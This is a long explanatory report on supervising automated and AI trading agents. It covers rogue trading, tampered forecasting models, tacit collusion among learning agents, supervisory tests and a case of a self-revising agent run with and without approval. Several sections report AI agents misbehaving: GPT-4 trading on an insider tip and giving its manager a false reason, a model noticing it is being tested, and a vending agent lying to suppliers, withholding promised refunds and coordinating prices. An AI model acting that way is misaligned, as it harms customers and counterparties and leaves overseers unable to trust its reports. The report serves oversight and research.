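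An agent that sells options can show small, steady gains for months while running the risk of a large loss. An option gives its buyer the right to buy or sell something at a set price. The seller receives a fee and keeps all of it if the price stays on the right side of that level, but can owe far more if the market moves sharply. Leeson secretly sold almost 71,000 options on the Nikkei and needed the index to stay at around 19,000 to 20,000. Six days after an earthquake struck Kobe on 17 January 1995, it stood at 17,950. A good record is therefore not enough to show that an agent selling options is safe. The supervisor also needs to calculate what its positions would be worth after a large market move, such as a 10% fall in a day.

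A rough estimate of the most a claimed edge could earn is often enough to test it. If the price gap between two exchanges is worth $10 per pair of contracts and an agent trades 2,000 pairs a day, it can earn at most $20,000 a day from that gap. A reported daily profit of $200,000 must have come mostly from something else. Baker and Walz's theory about client orders could also be tested, since the profit should have been higher on days when clients traded more.

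It makes sense to check the prices, positions and trades before crediting the agent with skill, because these checks are quick, while an edge can take weeks to confirm. A profit that passes every accounting test can still be improper, for example if agents earned it by colluding.

Attribution also depends on accurate inputs. The formula might have shown little wrong if Barings had applied it to its own books. Leeson's recorded positions were matched, so market moves would have accounted for almost none of the profit. His altered prices would have put the false profit into *T*, as a gain on the day's trades, leaving *U* close to zero. But comparing the recorded prices with the exchange's would have exposed the 168-point difference on 26 January, along with the account on the other side of the trade. The check therefore has to use records from a source that the trader or agent cannot edit.

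### Two Sigma: copied forecasts and live models

At the New York investment firm Two Sigma, trading was automated, and the alleged deception was in the models that guided it. The models predicted how securities would perform, and the firm used these predictions to decide what to buy and sell for its clients.

In January 2025 the SEC settled charges against two Two Sigma companies. According to its order, people who built models could change the settings of live models because they had unrestricted access to the database that stored those settings. Employees had recognised weaknesses of this kind by March 2019, but the firm did not deal with them until August 2023. Sanjay Wadhwa, then acting head of enforcement at the SEC, said, "Doing nothing for years is not the answer." The companies agreed to pay $90 million in penalties without admitting or denying the findings, Investment Executive reported.

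The SEC sued one of the firm's model builders, Jian Wu, that September. The SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025) alleges that between November 2021 and August 2023, Wu secretly changed at least fourteen models that he had created or helped to create. He allegedly told the firm that the models produced unique forecasts, when his changes had made them effectively copy the forecasts of other Two Sigma models, and received millions of dollars in extra pay as a result. Federal prosecutors brought criminal charges the same day and described Wu as a fugitive, according to Foley & Lardner's *Parallel SEC-Criminal Actions Have Not Gone Away* (2025).

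Copying a good forecast changes how much a firm bets on it. Suppose a firm averages the predictions of ten models. One predicts that a share will rise 2% and the other nine predict no change, so the average is 0.2%. If someone secretly makes four of the nine copy the first, five models now predict 2% and the average is 1%. A firm that sizes its trades by the average would buy five times as much, although nobody has learned anything new about the share. The SEC alleges that this type of effect occurred at Two Sigma, and that the firm traded in amounts, concentrations and frequencies that differed from its intended strategies.

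The changes cost some clients at least $165 million, which Two Sigma repaid. According to the January order, other client portfolios were better off by more than $400 million in total than they would have been without the changes. Overall, clients were about $235 million ahead before the repayment and more than $400 million ahead after it.

An overall gain does not excuse the changes. The clients' money was not pooled, so a client who lost $10 million got nothing from another client's gain of $25 million. The changes also exposed the clients who gained to risks the firm had not intended for them, and could have lost them money in a different market. They had hired Two Sigma to run particular strategies, and one employee had altered those strategies to make his own work look original. A firm that forgave unauthorised changes whenever they made money would be rewarding employees for gambling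 with clients' funds.

Ordinary profit attribution would not necessarily have caught this, because the trades and the profits were real. The firm would have had to split its results by model as well as by market. In the ten-model example, all four copies would look as accurate as the model they copied, and their builder could claim credit for four discoveries. It would help to measure how closely each model's forecasts follow those of the others, and to remove a model in a simulation and see how much worse the combined forecast gets. Removing a copy and giving its weight to models that add something new should not make the forecast worse.

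A kill switch would have been a crude remedy here, because halting every affected strategy would have interrupted trading for clients when the problem lay in the settings of particular models. A firm that stores approved settings separately and requires at least two people to change a live model can restore the approved settings instead. It should first check what else depends on them, since Knight's technicians made their problem worse by rolling back.

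### Alarms that respond to gains

A firm can set an alarm for unusually large gains as easily as for losses. Hummingbot, an open-source program for running automated trading strategies, lets the user choose a rate of profit or loss at which the bot stops, according to the *Kill Switch* page of its documentation. A setting of −5 stops the bot at a 5% loss, and a positive number stops it at a gain.

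One weakness of tying the switch to total return is that a market move can set it off even when the bot is doing exactly what its owner expects. In the documentation's example, a bot had bought three more units of the cryptocurrency ether than it had sold, and its return stood at about −0.1%. Ether's price then slipped from $202.72 to $200.54. The bot made no further trades, but its return fell to −0.36%, past the user's limit of −0.3%, and the switch stopped it. On the same figures, a limit of +0.3% would have stopped the bot if ether had risen to about $206.

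An alarm on unexplained profit would avoid this, because attribution first removes the profit that market moves explain. It should also cover unexplained losses, since hidden exposure can produce either. Where attribution is weak, simpler alarms on profit growth still have some value. Leeson's reported monthly profit averaged more than three times as much in 1994 as in 1993. If Barings had investigated any trader whose monthly profit was more than double the previous year's average, his false figures would have triggered an inquiry at some point in 1994, even if nobody suspected they were false.

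An alarm that stops trading when profits are unusually high can interrupt sound strategies, some of which earn most of their money on a few exceptional days. Suppose an agent makes $1 million a year, $600,000 of it on its ten best days. A switch that halted it halfway through each of those days could cost the firm $300,000 a year, even though the agent was working properly. Human traders might also respond to such alarms by hiding part of a good day's profit and reporting it later, which would make the firm's records less reliable.

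But an alarm can start an inquiry while the agent keeps trading, so that a false alarm takes some staff time without giving up the day's profit. If an analyst can check prices, positions and trades in two hours, fifty false alarms a year would take only 100 hours. Whether the agent should trade without extra limits during the inquiry depends on how much it could lose before the inquiry ends.

Barings also shows how investigating while trading continues can fail. Leeson kept trading through an audit in August, a review in December and a visit from the group treasurer in February. Those inquiries relied on his records or his cooperation, and none had a deadline after which the bank would stop funding him. According to The Independent's account of the Singapore report, the bank's risk committee told him to reduce his positions but did nothing to make sure he did. If an agent is left running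 during an inquiry, someone other than its owner should lead the inquiry, use outside data, and set a date when the agent will lose its funding if the profit is still unexplained.

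## Trading programs that profit by colluding or breaking rules

A firm can trace all of an agent's profit to real trades at real prices and still not know whether the agent earned it properly, because these records don't show what the agent would have earned by competing honestly. In several experiments, the extra profit came from conduct that a supervisor would forbid.

The best-studied example is collusion, in which competitors compete less aggressively so that each earns more than it would under full competition. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) found that fairly simple learning agents can collude without communicating or being told to.

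### The simulated market

In each round of the simulation, two agents trade a new asset that expires at the end of the round, like an option on its last day. Both know exactly what the asset will be worth. They trade alongside noise traders, who buy and sell at random, and investors who ignore news and buy more when the price is low. A market maker sets the price after seeing the total of the agents' and noise traders' orders, so an agent that buys heavily on good news raises the price it pays.

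Before each order, an agent receives the current asset's value, the previous asset's value and the previous price. It doesn't receive the other agent's orders or any information that another agent exists. Its reward is its own profit, which is the number of units it buys multiplied by value minus price.

The agents use Q-learning, a basic form of reinforcement learning. Each keeps a table with a score, *Q*, for every order size in every situation it can observe. After a round, it updates the score of the order it just placed:

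new *Q* = 0.99 × old *Q* + 0.01 × (profit + 0.95 × best *Q* in the next situation)

The last term makes an agent account for how today's order affects tomorrow's opportunities. At first the agents choose order sizes at random, and over time they increasingly choose the size with the highest score. Dou and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each type of market and ended a session only when neither agent's strategy had changed for a million rounds. Sessions lasted between 20 million and 50 billion rounds.

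They measured collusion as

*Δ* = (*A* − *C*) / (*M* − *C*)

where *A* is the agents' actual profit, *C* is what they would earn by competing, and *M* is what they would earn by acting as a single firm. A score of 0 means full competition and 1 means a perfect cartel. With little random trading and many investors who ignored news, the average score was about 0.75, and the agents earned about 10% more than competitors would. As random trading increased, the score fell and then rose again, because a different mechanism took over.

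The agents' gains came from other participants. In the quiet market, each agent earned about 54 units and the investors who ignored news lost about 108. When random trading was heavy, the agents earned about the same, but 20 units of it came from the noise traders. Collusion also made prices reflect the assets' value less accurately.

### Why holding back pays

Trading agents can have an incentive to collude. Suppose two agents have information that a share is worth 12 cents more than its current price, and every 1,000 shares they buy raises the price they both pay by one cent. Each can buy 3,000 or 4,000 shares. If both buy 3,000, the price rises six cents and each earns six cents a share, or $180.

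| | B buys 3,000 | B buys 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| **A buys 3,000** | A earns $180, B earns $180 | A earns $150, B earns $200 |
| **A buys 4,000** | A earns $200, B earns $150 | A earns $160, B earns $160 |

Whatever B does, A earns more in that round by buying 4,000. The same is true for B, so two competitors end up with $160 each, although both would prefer $180.

They can keep the $180 if cheating is punished. Suppose A buys 4,000 once, earning an extra $20, and both agents then buy 4,000 for the next two rounds. A earns $20 less than usual in each of those rounds. Even if A values each later round at 95% of the one before, as the agents in the simulation do, the punishment costs it about $37, which is more than the $20 it gained by cheating.

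### Two ways to collude without talking

The agents can see the last price but not each other's orders. In the example, a rise of six cents means both held back, and a rise of seven means one of them cheated. In the quiet market, the agents learned to trade cautiously after a moderate price move and aggressively after a large one. Each had found which order size earned the most after each kind of price move, without any notion of punishment.

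Dou and colleagues tested this by adding an unexpected outside order that moved the price against the agents. When the outside order was 0.25% of an agent's usual order, the agents did not react. At 2.5%, 11.5% and 15%, they traded more aggressively in the next round, by similar amounts each time, as if the price had crossed a threshold. The reaction was much weaker a round later. When the researchers forced one agent to cheat, both agents traded aggressively in the next round and both lost money by doing so. When the researchers hid the last price from the agents, *Δ* fell to zero.

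This mechanism fails when random trading is heavy, because a large price move then reveals little about the other agent. Even then, the agents earned more than they would have by competing, because of a flaw in how they learn.

Suppose B buys 3,000 shares and random orders are equally likely to push the price up or down by ten cents. If A buys 4,000, it loses $200 in a bad round and makes $600 in a good one, for an average of $200. If A buys 3,000, it loses $120 or makes $480, for an average of $180. The larger order is better on average but looks worse after a run of bad luck. After such a run, an agent lowers its score for the larger order and stops placing it, so it never gets the results that would correct the score. After a lucky run, the agent keeps placing the order, and later results bring the score back to normal. Over time, both agents abandon aggressive orders that would have paid.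 Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity", and it is profitable because both agents do it.

Markets can usually cope with naive traders whose mistakes are independent. The survey *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) warns that agents trained on similar data or running the same model may make the same mistakes. In Wharton's *AI-Powered Collusion in Financial Markets*, Goldstein says that similar algorithms make collusion easier but are not necessary for it. A firm therefore cannot rule out collusion just because it uses its own algorithm.

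### What a supervisor of one agent would see

The supervisor of a colluding agent would see steady profits and orders well within every limit. The agent would look prudent because it trades less than it could. Profit attribution would account for all the profit, because the agent did buy shares for less than they were worth.

The supervisor cannot detect collusion from the profit record because they don't know what the agent would have earned in competition. In the example, collusion raises profit from $160 to $180. With the random orders added, a colluding agent's profit varies by $300 either side of its average, so the supervisor would need about 900 rounds to distinguish the two averages with reasonable confidence. Even then, they would need to know that $160 was the right comparison, and the extra $20 could equally come from better forecasts or a weaker rival.

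Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, trained small language models to set prices for competing firms. One group trained against a rival that copied the agent's last price, and another against a rival that kept undercutting it. The researchers then paired agents with copies of themselves. In the main comparison, both kinds of pair charged about twice their costs and earned about one and a half times the competitive profit. The researchers then forced one firm to cut its price by 10%. Agents trained against the copying rival ignored the cut, so it was profitable. Agents trained against the undercutting rival matched it in full, so the firm that made the cut lost money. Prices and profits alone had not shown which pairs would enforce high prices and which could be profitably undercut.

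### Would this happen in a real market?

Yang (2025), in workshop slides that share the paper's title, *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, questioned whether firms really train agents for so long and whether markets stay the same long enough to supply the data. At one round a second, even 20 million rounds would take more than three years of normal trading days.

Dou and colleagues reply that funds often train such agents in simulated markets before letting them trade. That answers the question of time, but an agent trained in its own firm's simulator does not meet the real rival with which it would have to learn to hold back. Tran and Yu found that what an agent learns depends heavily on the rival it trains against, and that agents trained only against copies of themselves did not learn to punish.

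Training agents less might not make them more competitive. HEC Paris' *AI trading algorithms can make markets less competitive* describes market-making agents that stop cutting their prices too soon. They might need billions of trades to learn to compete properly, and markets change too fast to provide that many. Newer learning methods may also reach high prices faster. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* cites work from 2026 in which one such method reached them much faster than Q-learning, though in a market for goods rather than securities.

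Tran and Yu also tested Q-learning agents in a trading market. At ordinary levels of random trading, the agents limited their trading almost as much as a cartel would, but when one cheated, the other never reacted. Cheating raised the cheater's profit by 23% of what a competitor earns in a round. An agent built to ignore the future, which punishment could not deter, traded even less. With little random trading, rivals reacted weakly, and cheating was still profitable. These results suggest that punishment needs rather special conditions. They do not refute the earlier result, because Dou and colleagues found that punishment works only with a large group of investors who ignore news, and Tran and Yu's market lacks such a group.

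The learning flaw seems the more likely of the two to appear in practice, since an agent can become too cautious on its own. In the simulations by Dou and colleagues, collusion by either route weakened as the number of informed agents rose towards nine. They describe their study as a proof of concept, and no one has yet shown the same results in live trading.

Others dispute the word "collusion". Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, questions whether there can be collusion without an agreement, or wrongdoing without intent. Dou and colleagues define collusion by behaviour instead. Under their definition, agents collude when they earn more than competitors would and each could briefly gain at the other's expense by changing its strategy. Goldstein told Rogelberg (2025), in *‘Artificial stupidity’ made AI trading bots spontaneously form cartels when left unsupervised*,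 that looking for communication is the wrong way to think about algorithms. The investors on the other side lose the same amount under either definition, but Brown's objection still matters to a supervisor because the law often depends on whether there was an agreement.

### Language-model agents that break rules knowingly

A Q-learning agent has no idea that a rule exists. A language model can read the rule, and may break it anyway.

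The best-known early demonstration is *Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure* (2023), from the British AI safety organisation Apollo Research. Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn had OpenAI's GPT-4 trade shares for an invented firm that was under pressure to improve its results. A colleague gave it a tip about a merger that was not yet public. GPT-4 had been told that the firm's management disapproved of insider trading, but in most runs it bought shares on the tip, and it usually gave its manager a different reason for the trade.

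GPT-4 is long out of date, and developers have since trained models specifically against this kind of concealment. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by Schoen and colleagues at Apollo and OpenAI, reports that such training reduced the rate at which OpenAI's o3 secretly broke rules from 13% to 0.4% across a wide range of tests. But the trained model's output also mentioned more often that it was probably being tested, which accounts for some of the improvement. A supervisor should therefore be cautious about a clean result if the agent could recognise the situation as a test.

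More recent models do not seem to tacitly collude when trading. Tran and Yu tested several, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, in a simulated market without giving them special training, and none punished a rival unless told to. GPT-5.5 traded at almost exactly the competitive level. In the pricing game, GPT-5.2 matched a rival's price cut but reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions.

Trading programs can still collude openly. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run businesses, reported on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026). The agent started with $500 and ran a vending-machine business for a simulated year. It found suppliers by email, negotiated with them, set prices and answered customers' complaints. Its instructions were to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance. It finished with about $8,000 on average, against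 about $5,500 for the previous best model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

Some of the agent's methods would have alarmed a real owner. It promised a customer a refund for an expired snack, then decided not to pay, reasoning that every dollar counted. It lied to suppliers about what their competitors were charging. In a version with three competing agents, it persuaded them to charge the same prices as it did, such as $2.50 for standard items and $3 for water, and congratulated itself when they raised theirs.

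The extreme instruction makes it hard to say how often an agent would do this in an ordinary job, and Andon Labs noted signs that the model had identified its environment as a simulation. But the experiment shows why an owner should not judge an agent by its results. This agent ranked first by balance, and its misconduct showed only in its emails and in the gap between the refunds it promised and those it paid.

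### Who answers for manipulation nobody ordered

The Dutch markets authority (AFM) stated in *AI in Capital Markets* (April 2026) that a firm remains fully accountable for what its systems do, however complex they are and even if they teach themselves.

AFM's main example is spoofing, which FMSB also feared an agent might teach itself. Such an agent learns only that placing and cancelling orders gets it a better price, and has no concept of misleading anyone. AFM adds that prohibiting spoofing in the agent's objective may not remove the behaviour completely, and that later training can weaken the protection.

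Under EU law, a regulator can act against a firm for market manipulation without proving that anybody meant to mislead. Article 12 of the Market Abuse Regulation defines manipulation to include placing orders that give, or are likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price. The firm may defend itself by showing that it had a legitimate reason and followed an accepted market practice. AFM also points to RTS 6, the standard that requires kill switches, which says that trading algorithms must not behave in an unintended manner. A firm could therefore breach its duty to control an agent even if the agent's orders did not amount to manipulation.

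US law gives a firm more room to defend itself. It defines spoofing in futures markets as bidding or offering with the intent to cancel before execution, and it is unclear whose intent counts when software discovers the tactic. Regulators could still pursue the firm for poor supervision, and the argument that nobody intended to spoof becomes much weaker once a supervisor has seen the pattern and left the agent running.

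Competition law is harder to enforce against programs that collude without communicating. Dou and colleagues note that US competition law applies to securities trading, but that authorities look for communication or shared intent, and their agents had neither. An exchange of emails fixing the price of water looks much more like the kind of agreement that authorities try to find.

AFM proposed several changes for discussion:

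- Firms should be able to demonstrate that an agent's safeguards still work after it goes live and after each retraining.
- They should record every version of the model, its retraining, any change to its objective, and every time someone intervened.
- Every agent that can place, change, route or cancel orders should have a named person or company responsible for it, and any agent it creates should inherit its regulatory status.
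- Regulators should watch how agents behave in live markets and not rely only on the safeguards built into them.

These are not yet rules. The AFM calls the study exploratory and plans to discuss it with firms and other European regulators. The record of objective changes would be particularly useful to a supervisor because it would help show whether a new pattern began when someone changed what the agent was rewarded for.

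### Signals that could justify a halt

A suspicious order pattern is the strongest reason to stop an agent at once. Suppose an agent sells 5,000 shares in a minute while also placing orders to buy 50,000, and cancels nearly all of those orders as soon as its sales go through. Many legitimate agents cancel most of their orders, so a high cancellation rate alone is weak evidence of manipulation. The supervisor should check whether large buy orders appear mainly when the agent is selling and disappear once it has sold. If they do, further trading may send more false signals to the market, so the supervisor should halt the agent and cancel its open orders before working out how it learned the tactic.

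A message to a competitor proposing a common price also justifies an immediate halt, because sending it is itself the misconduct. An agent's private notes are weaker evidence, because they don't always match what it does. In Tran and Yu's pricing game, GPT-5.2 wrote about price wars or retaliation in 46% of its responses. Some other models wrote about them too but never retaliated. An agent that breaks the rules may also hide it, as GPT-4 did when it gave its manager an innocent explanation for an insider trade.

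A supervisor can check whether an agent punishes its rivals by testing a copy while the original keeps trading. Tran and Yu run two identical copies of a market and force a rival to cheat in one. A firm has no access to its rivals' software, but it can give two copies of its own agent data that differ only in the last price. If the copy given the larger price move trades much more aggressively, even though its estimate of the asset's value is unchanged, it may have learned a price trigger.

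The result needs a baseline, because an honest agent also reacts to its competitors. Tran and Yu calculated that a pricing agent maximizing only its current profit would match 29% to 44% of a rival's price cut, so only a stronger reaction suggests punishment. A firm would also have to repeat the test many times, because language models' answers vary from run to run. When the researchers ran two unaltered copies of a model through OpenAI's online service, the copies gave the same answer only 23% to 45% of the time.

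Supervisors can also detect insider trading by altering an agent's inputs. If a language-model agent buys a share after receiving a tip, the supervisor can rerun the decision with the tip removed and everything else unchanged. If the agent no longer buys the share in most reruns, the tip probably caused the purchase, whatever reason the agent gave. That would justify halting the agent, since it may be breaking the law and has also misled its supervisor.

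A reaction that looks like punishment is less urgent if the agent's orders are otherwise lawful. The supervisor could cap the agent's trading size while someone repeats the test, and withdraw that version if the result holds up. Removing the last price from the agent's inputs ended the collusion in the quiet market, but Dou and colleagues warn that limiting an agent's memory can make the learning flaw worse.

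An agent with that flaw would pass the reaction test, because it doesn't respond to its rival. The firm can look for the flaw by having a copy of the agent place larger orders in a simulator. If the larger orders reliably earn more, the agent has become too cautious. The flaw hardly justifies using a kill switch, and the firm has its own reason to retrain the agent, because the agent is missing profits.

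## A self-revising trading agent run with and without human approval, 2026

Some agents now rewrite their own trading rules. Their supervisors must either approve each change before it takes effect or inspect the changes afterwards. Zhang (2026), in *AllPath*, describes a trading agent that ran under both arrangements within two months.

AllPath is a personal system that trades US shares and options in a paper account, using real prices and simulated money. It also keeps a shadow account, a local record that mirrors its supervisor's real holdings and never sends orders. Zhang, the supervisor whose judgement the study examines, is also the paper's first author. The counts come from the system's log.

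### How the agent changes its rules

Each strategy is a text file containing a thesis explaining why the position exists and a set of rules. An example file for the chipmaker Nvidia has a rule to buy $8,000 of shares if the price is below $205 and the account holds none. Another sells all the shares if the price falls below $170. The file also records whether the strategy is active and how much authority it has. When a rule's condition is met, AllPath notifies Zhang, queues an order for approval, or trades at once, depending on the strategy's level of authority.

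While the market is open, a rules engine made of ordinary code, with no language model, compares the active strategies with current prices every 15 to 60 minutes. Every order then goes through a risk check that caps its value and the number of trades per day.

The language model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, does its main work after the market closes. Each night it receives a briefing on the day's trades and prices, looks up more information in up to 12 steps, and writes a report. It can also propose changes to a strategy's thesis and rules, but it cannot place orders or edit the files itself.

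Before a change takes effect, code checks that the strategy file is still identical to the one the model worked from, that the version number has gone up, and that only the thesis and rules differ. The first check prevents an old proposal from overwriting a newer change. Suppose Zhang raises a stop-loss, the price at which the agent sells to limit a loss, from $140 to $150 while an older proposal containing $140 is still waiting. Without the check, approving that proposal would silently return the stop-loss to $140. An independent reviewer found a fault of this kind before the code went live.

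The agent cannot give itself more authority or switch off the monitoring of a strategy, because proposals cannot change those settings. But some strategies are already authorized to trade automatically. If changes to their rules also need no approval, the agent can add a rule that later triggers a trade, and no one will have approved either the rule or the order.

### Four approvals and two vetoes

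From 11 to 27 August 2026, every proposal waited for Zhang. The nightly review produced six, of which Zhang approved four and vetoed two.

The first proposal fixed a mistake in the Nvidia strategy, which was supposed to stop buying once the holding reached a certain fraction of the account. AllPath writes fractions as decimals, so 20% is 0.2, but one rule allowed buying whenever the fraction was below 12. A fraction of the account can't reach 12, so the limit had no effect. The model identified the error and proposed limits of 0.16 and 0.2, which Zhang approved.

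Both vetoes concerned chip shares that had risen sharply, those of Nvidia and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. The strategies were waiting to buy after a fall, and the rise had left their buying prices well below the market. The agent proposed buying closer to the current price, and for Nvidia it also wanted to raise the limits on the size of the position. It argued that this was not chasing a rising price. Zhang thought the rally was part of the usual cycle in chip shares and that the strategies should wait for prices to come back down.

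Both proposals had passed every code check because none included a view on the chip industry. Zhang could have added a rule against raising a buying price after a large rise, but it would also have blocked sensible changes when a company's prospects had improved. Writing the belief into the notes the model reads might have prevented these two proposals. But a supervisor can't write down every such belief in advance, and may only notice one when a proposal conflicts with it.

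The vetoes don't show that Zhang was right about chip shares. Zhang doesn't report the account's returns and considers the period too short to judge them. The explanation also dates from 12 September, about two weeks after one veto and three weeks after the other.

### Fifty-six changes without approval

On the evening of 27 August, Zhang changed one setting so that proposals from the nightly review took effect automatically if they passed the code checks.

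| | Approval required, 11–27 August | No approval, 27 August–2 October |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals from the nightly review | 6 | 56 |
| Changes applied | 4 | 56 |
| Rejected by code checks | 0 | 0 |
| Time from proposal to outcome | Median of 8.8 hours | About two minutes at most |

The 56 changes affected 20 strategies across the two accounts. The agent moved four stop-losses closer to the market price and five further away, so it did not steadily loosen its own limits. It also added 19 rules. Zhang later removed 11 of them, after a median of eight days, by asking for changes in a separate chat with the agent. Every change made in that chat still needed approval.

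On 31 August the agent added the same rule, for salvaging some value from options, to four strategies, and on 8 September Zhang removed all four copies. The 11 removals therefore represent at most eight separate judgements. Zhang may also have removed some rules while reorganising a strategy for other reasons, so 11 out of 19 is not an error rate. The agent edited the conditions of existing rules 67 times, and none of those edits was reversed. The edits may have been better than the additions, but a changed number is also easier to overlook than a new rule.

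The comparison between the two periods is also weak. The market changed between them, and six proposals are too few to estimate how often Zhang would have vetoed the later ones. Because no money was at risk, Zhang may have been less careful or less anxious than someone supervising a real account.

The code checks rejected nothing in either period. *ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, 2026), which proposes controls for AI agents that coordinate hospital care, treats a near-zero rejection rate as a reason for immediate review, because an agent may have learned to satisfy the checks without doing the job properly. AllPath has a more ordinary explanation, which is that its code runs similar checks when the model first makes a proposal, so badly formed proposals seldom get further. A firm can test such checks by planting faults. When Wu and colleagues did this with a prototype, their checks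 caught about nine in ten. But planted faults only test for mistakes that someone has thought of, and AllPath's checks were never designed to assess whether a new rule was wise.

### Reviewing a change before or after it takes effect

Deleting a bad rule does not undo the trades an agent has already made on it. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) says that if an agent takes an irreversible step before it asks for approval, the request is "notification rather than control". Reviewing a rule after the agent adopts it therefore works only if the supervisor gets to it before the agent trades on it.

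The median delay of eight days was long by this standard. It covers five or six trading days, during which the rules engine would have checked a rule roughly 40 to 150 times. Zhang doesn't report how many trades the 11 removed rules made, so we can't tell what the delay cost.

Requiring approval for these changes would have done little harm, because the US stock market is closed for 17.5 hours overnight. A change that the model proposes in the evening and Zhang approves 8.8 hours later can still be ready for the next morning's trading, so applying it within two minutes gains nothing. The longest wait, 80.7 hours over a weekend, did use up trading time, because a normal weekend closure lasts only 65.5 hours. But while a change awaits approval, the rest of the system keeps running, with the old rules and stop-losses in force. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) more generally recommends pausing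 only the actions that depend on a pending decision.

Waiting for approval is a bigger problem for orders, which arise while prices are moving. Zhang approved eleven of the twelve share orders that went through the queue. In a note to itself, the agent put the delay at about 20 to 120 minutes for volatile shares. In one case, a rule was supposed to sell shares in the memory-chip maker Micron above $1,050, but the sale went through at $1,038, about 1% lower.

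During the second period, AllPath let rule changes take effect at night without approval but still required approval for some orders during the day, when it was more expensive. Approving orders gives the supervisor a last chance to catch a bad rule before it causes a trade. A supervisor who approves rule changes overnight has less need of that chance and can let routine orders go through under fixed limits.

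A third option is to let the agent work alone and ask a person only when a risk signal appears, such as an irreversible action or low confidence. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes this as a common pattern, alongside approval beforehand and review afterwards. For AllPath, the signal could be any change that raises a position limit or adds a rule to buy. Both proposals that Zhang vetoed would have triggered it.

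Programmers who use AI agents also tend to stop approving each step. New users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, let it run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, and the share rises with experience. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* adds that experienced users interrupt the agent more often when something looks wrong, but interrupting works only if they can see the problem.

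Programmers in one experiment often missed faults that an automatic test did not catch. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers each completed six tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks the agent's code failed an automatic test, and participants readily noticed the fault. In others the code was wrong but passed the test. Participants fixed only 28 of these 71 faults, although they had been told that passing did not guarantee correct code. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the result at four or five out of five.

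The participants were programmers working for about an hour, not traders watching an account they knew well. But a flawed trading rule resembles the hidden faults in the experiment because it can be well formed and still be a bad idea. The experiment also gives supervisors a reason not to rely on their confidence after a review. Participants spent nearly twice as long on the tasks in which they caught the fault, though they presumably spent some of that time fixing it.

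### When the screens looked normal

For several days, all four of AllPath's live strategies had no working stop-losses, because their files were still marked as drafts and the rules engine monitors only active strategies. Every screen displayed them as normal. No check failed, because the engine is supposed to ignore drafts. Zhang eventually found the problem by hand.

AllPath now puts a permanent "not monitored" label on any strategy the engine is not monitoring. It also shows how long ago the engine last ran, or that monitoring is paused because the market is closed. Both are necessary. The time of the last run would not have revealed the problem with the drafts, because the engine was running normally but had nothing to monitor.

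Another screen gave the wrong time for a trade. AllPath sent an order at 4:27 p.m. on a Monday, after the market had closed, and displayed it as completed, but the trade took place at 9:34 the next morning. For 17 hours Zhang believed the trade was finished, when the order was still open and could have been cancelled. A supervisor who makes that mistake in an emergency might not try to cancel the order.

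While running without approval, AllPath also recorded orders that did not exist. It tried to trade options while the market was closed, and the broker's system returned a success code but no order number. AllPath logged the orders as submitted, so five rules meant to trade only once counted as used and could not trade until someone reset them by hand. Zhang found this by reading the trading journal, and AllPath now treats a reply without an order number as an error.

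Zhang lists 20 defects. An independent reviewer caught 13 of them before the code went live by trying to make the system fail. Six appeared only in live operation, and Zhang thinks a test on past prices would have revealed none of these six. They arose from mismatches between AllPath, its broker and its screens, which such a test leaves out.

The fixes made hidden conditions visible, as the failed test did for the programmers. Labeling every unusual condition would eventually cause warning fatigue, so the most prominent labels should be kept for conditions that leave a position unprotected.

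### Thirteen days without stop-losses

Hygentra, which builds AI trading agents, had a more serious gap in protection the same month. *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* (Naja, Odtallah and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,627 trades made by four of the company's own agents, mostly in cryptocurrencies, from February to August 2026. In each trade, a language model chooses what to buy or sell and sets a stop-loss and a profit target, and a separate engine carries out the orders. Most of the trades were simulated at live prices, but from 21 July some were real orders.

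Between 13 and 25 August, a configuration flag stopped the engine from carrying out stop-losses and profit targets, although each trade still had a stop-loss on record. Staff had changed the flag while moving the company's systems. Bitcoin rose by more than 7% on each of two days during the outage, so an agent betting on a fall could have lost heavily.

The outage improved some of the results. Other processes, such as programs that match the company's records with the exchange's, closed 30 positions that the engine would normally have managed. The percentage returns on all of Agent-3's trades add up to +9.9 points with those trades included and −4.7 without them, so one of the four agents looks profitable only because of trades made while its protection was off.

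A loss alarm would have been a poor way to discover the outage. Even the trade log could mislead a supervisor, because when the engine came back on, it recorded overdue stop-losses at their original prices. Naja and colleagues disclose the outage and give results with and without the affected trades. They also found that 97.5% of losses by value over the whole period fell within the agents' stop-losses, but that figure can't show whether a stop-loss would have worked on a particular day in August.

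A supervisor needs to know how many open positions have a stop-loss that would work now. The number of stop-losses on record would have looked reassuring throughout the outage. A better test is to open a very small position each day with a stop-loss close to the market price, and raise an alarm if the engine fails to close it.

### Why closing an option must not hit a value cap

A cap on order value can stop an agent from getting out of a position, just as a kill switch that blocks every order can. AllPath caps the value of each order, but it exempts orders that close an option position. Suppose the cap is $2,000 and the agent buys an option for $1,500, which then rises to $6,000. Without the exemption, the risk check would reject the sale as too large, and the option could lose all its value before anyone changed the cap. Zhang describes a check that can trap someone in a position as a hazard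 in itself.

The exemption is safer in AllPath than it would be in many firms, because AllPath never sells options it doesn't own. The most it can lose on an option is what it paid, and closing the position ends that risk. But if the option protects shares against a fall, selling it leaves the shares exposed. The exemption also doesn't cover the daily trade limit, which could still block an exit on a busy day.

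During the period without approval, AllPath's connection failed when a program it used for options went missing. A strategy's shares had already been sold, but its options stayed open for another two and a half hours while AllPath tried and failed 18 times to close them.

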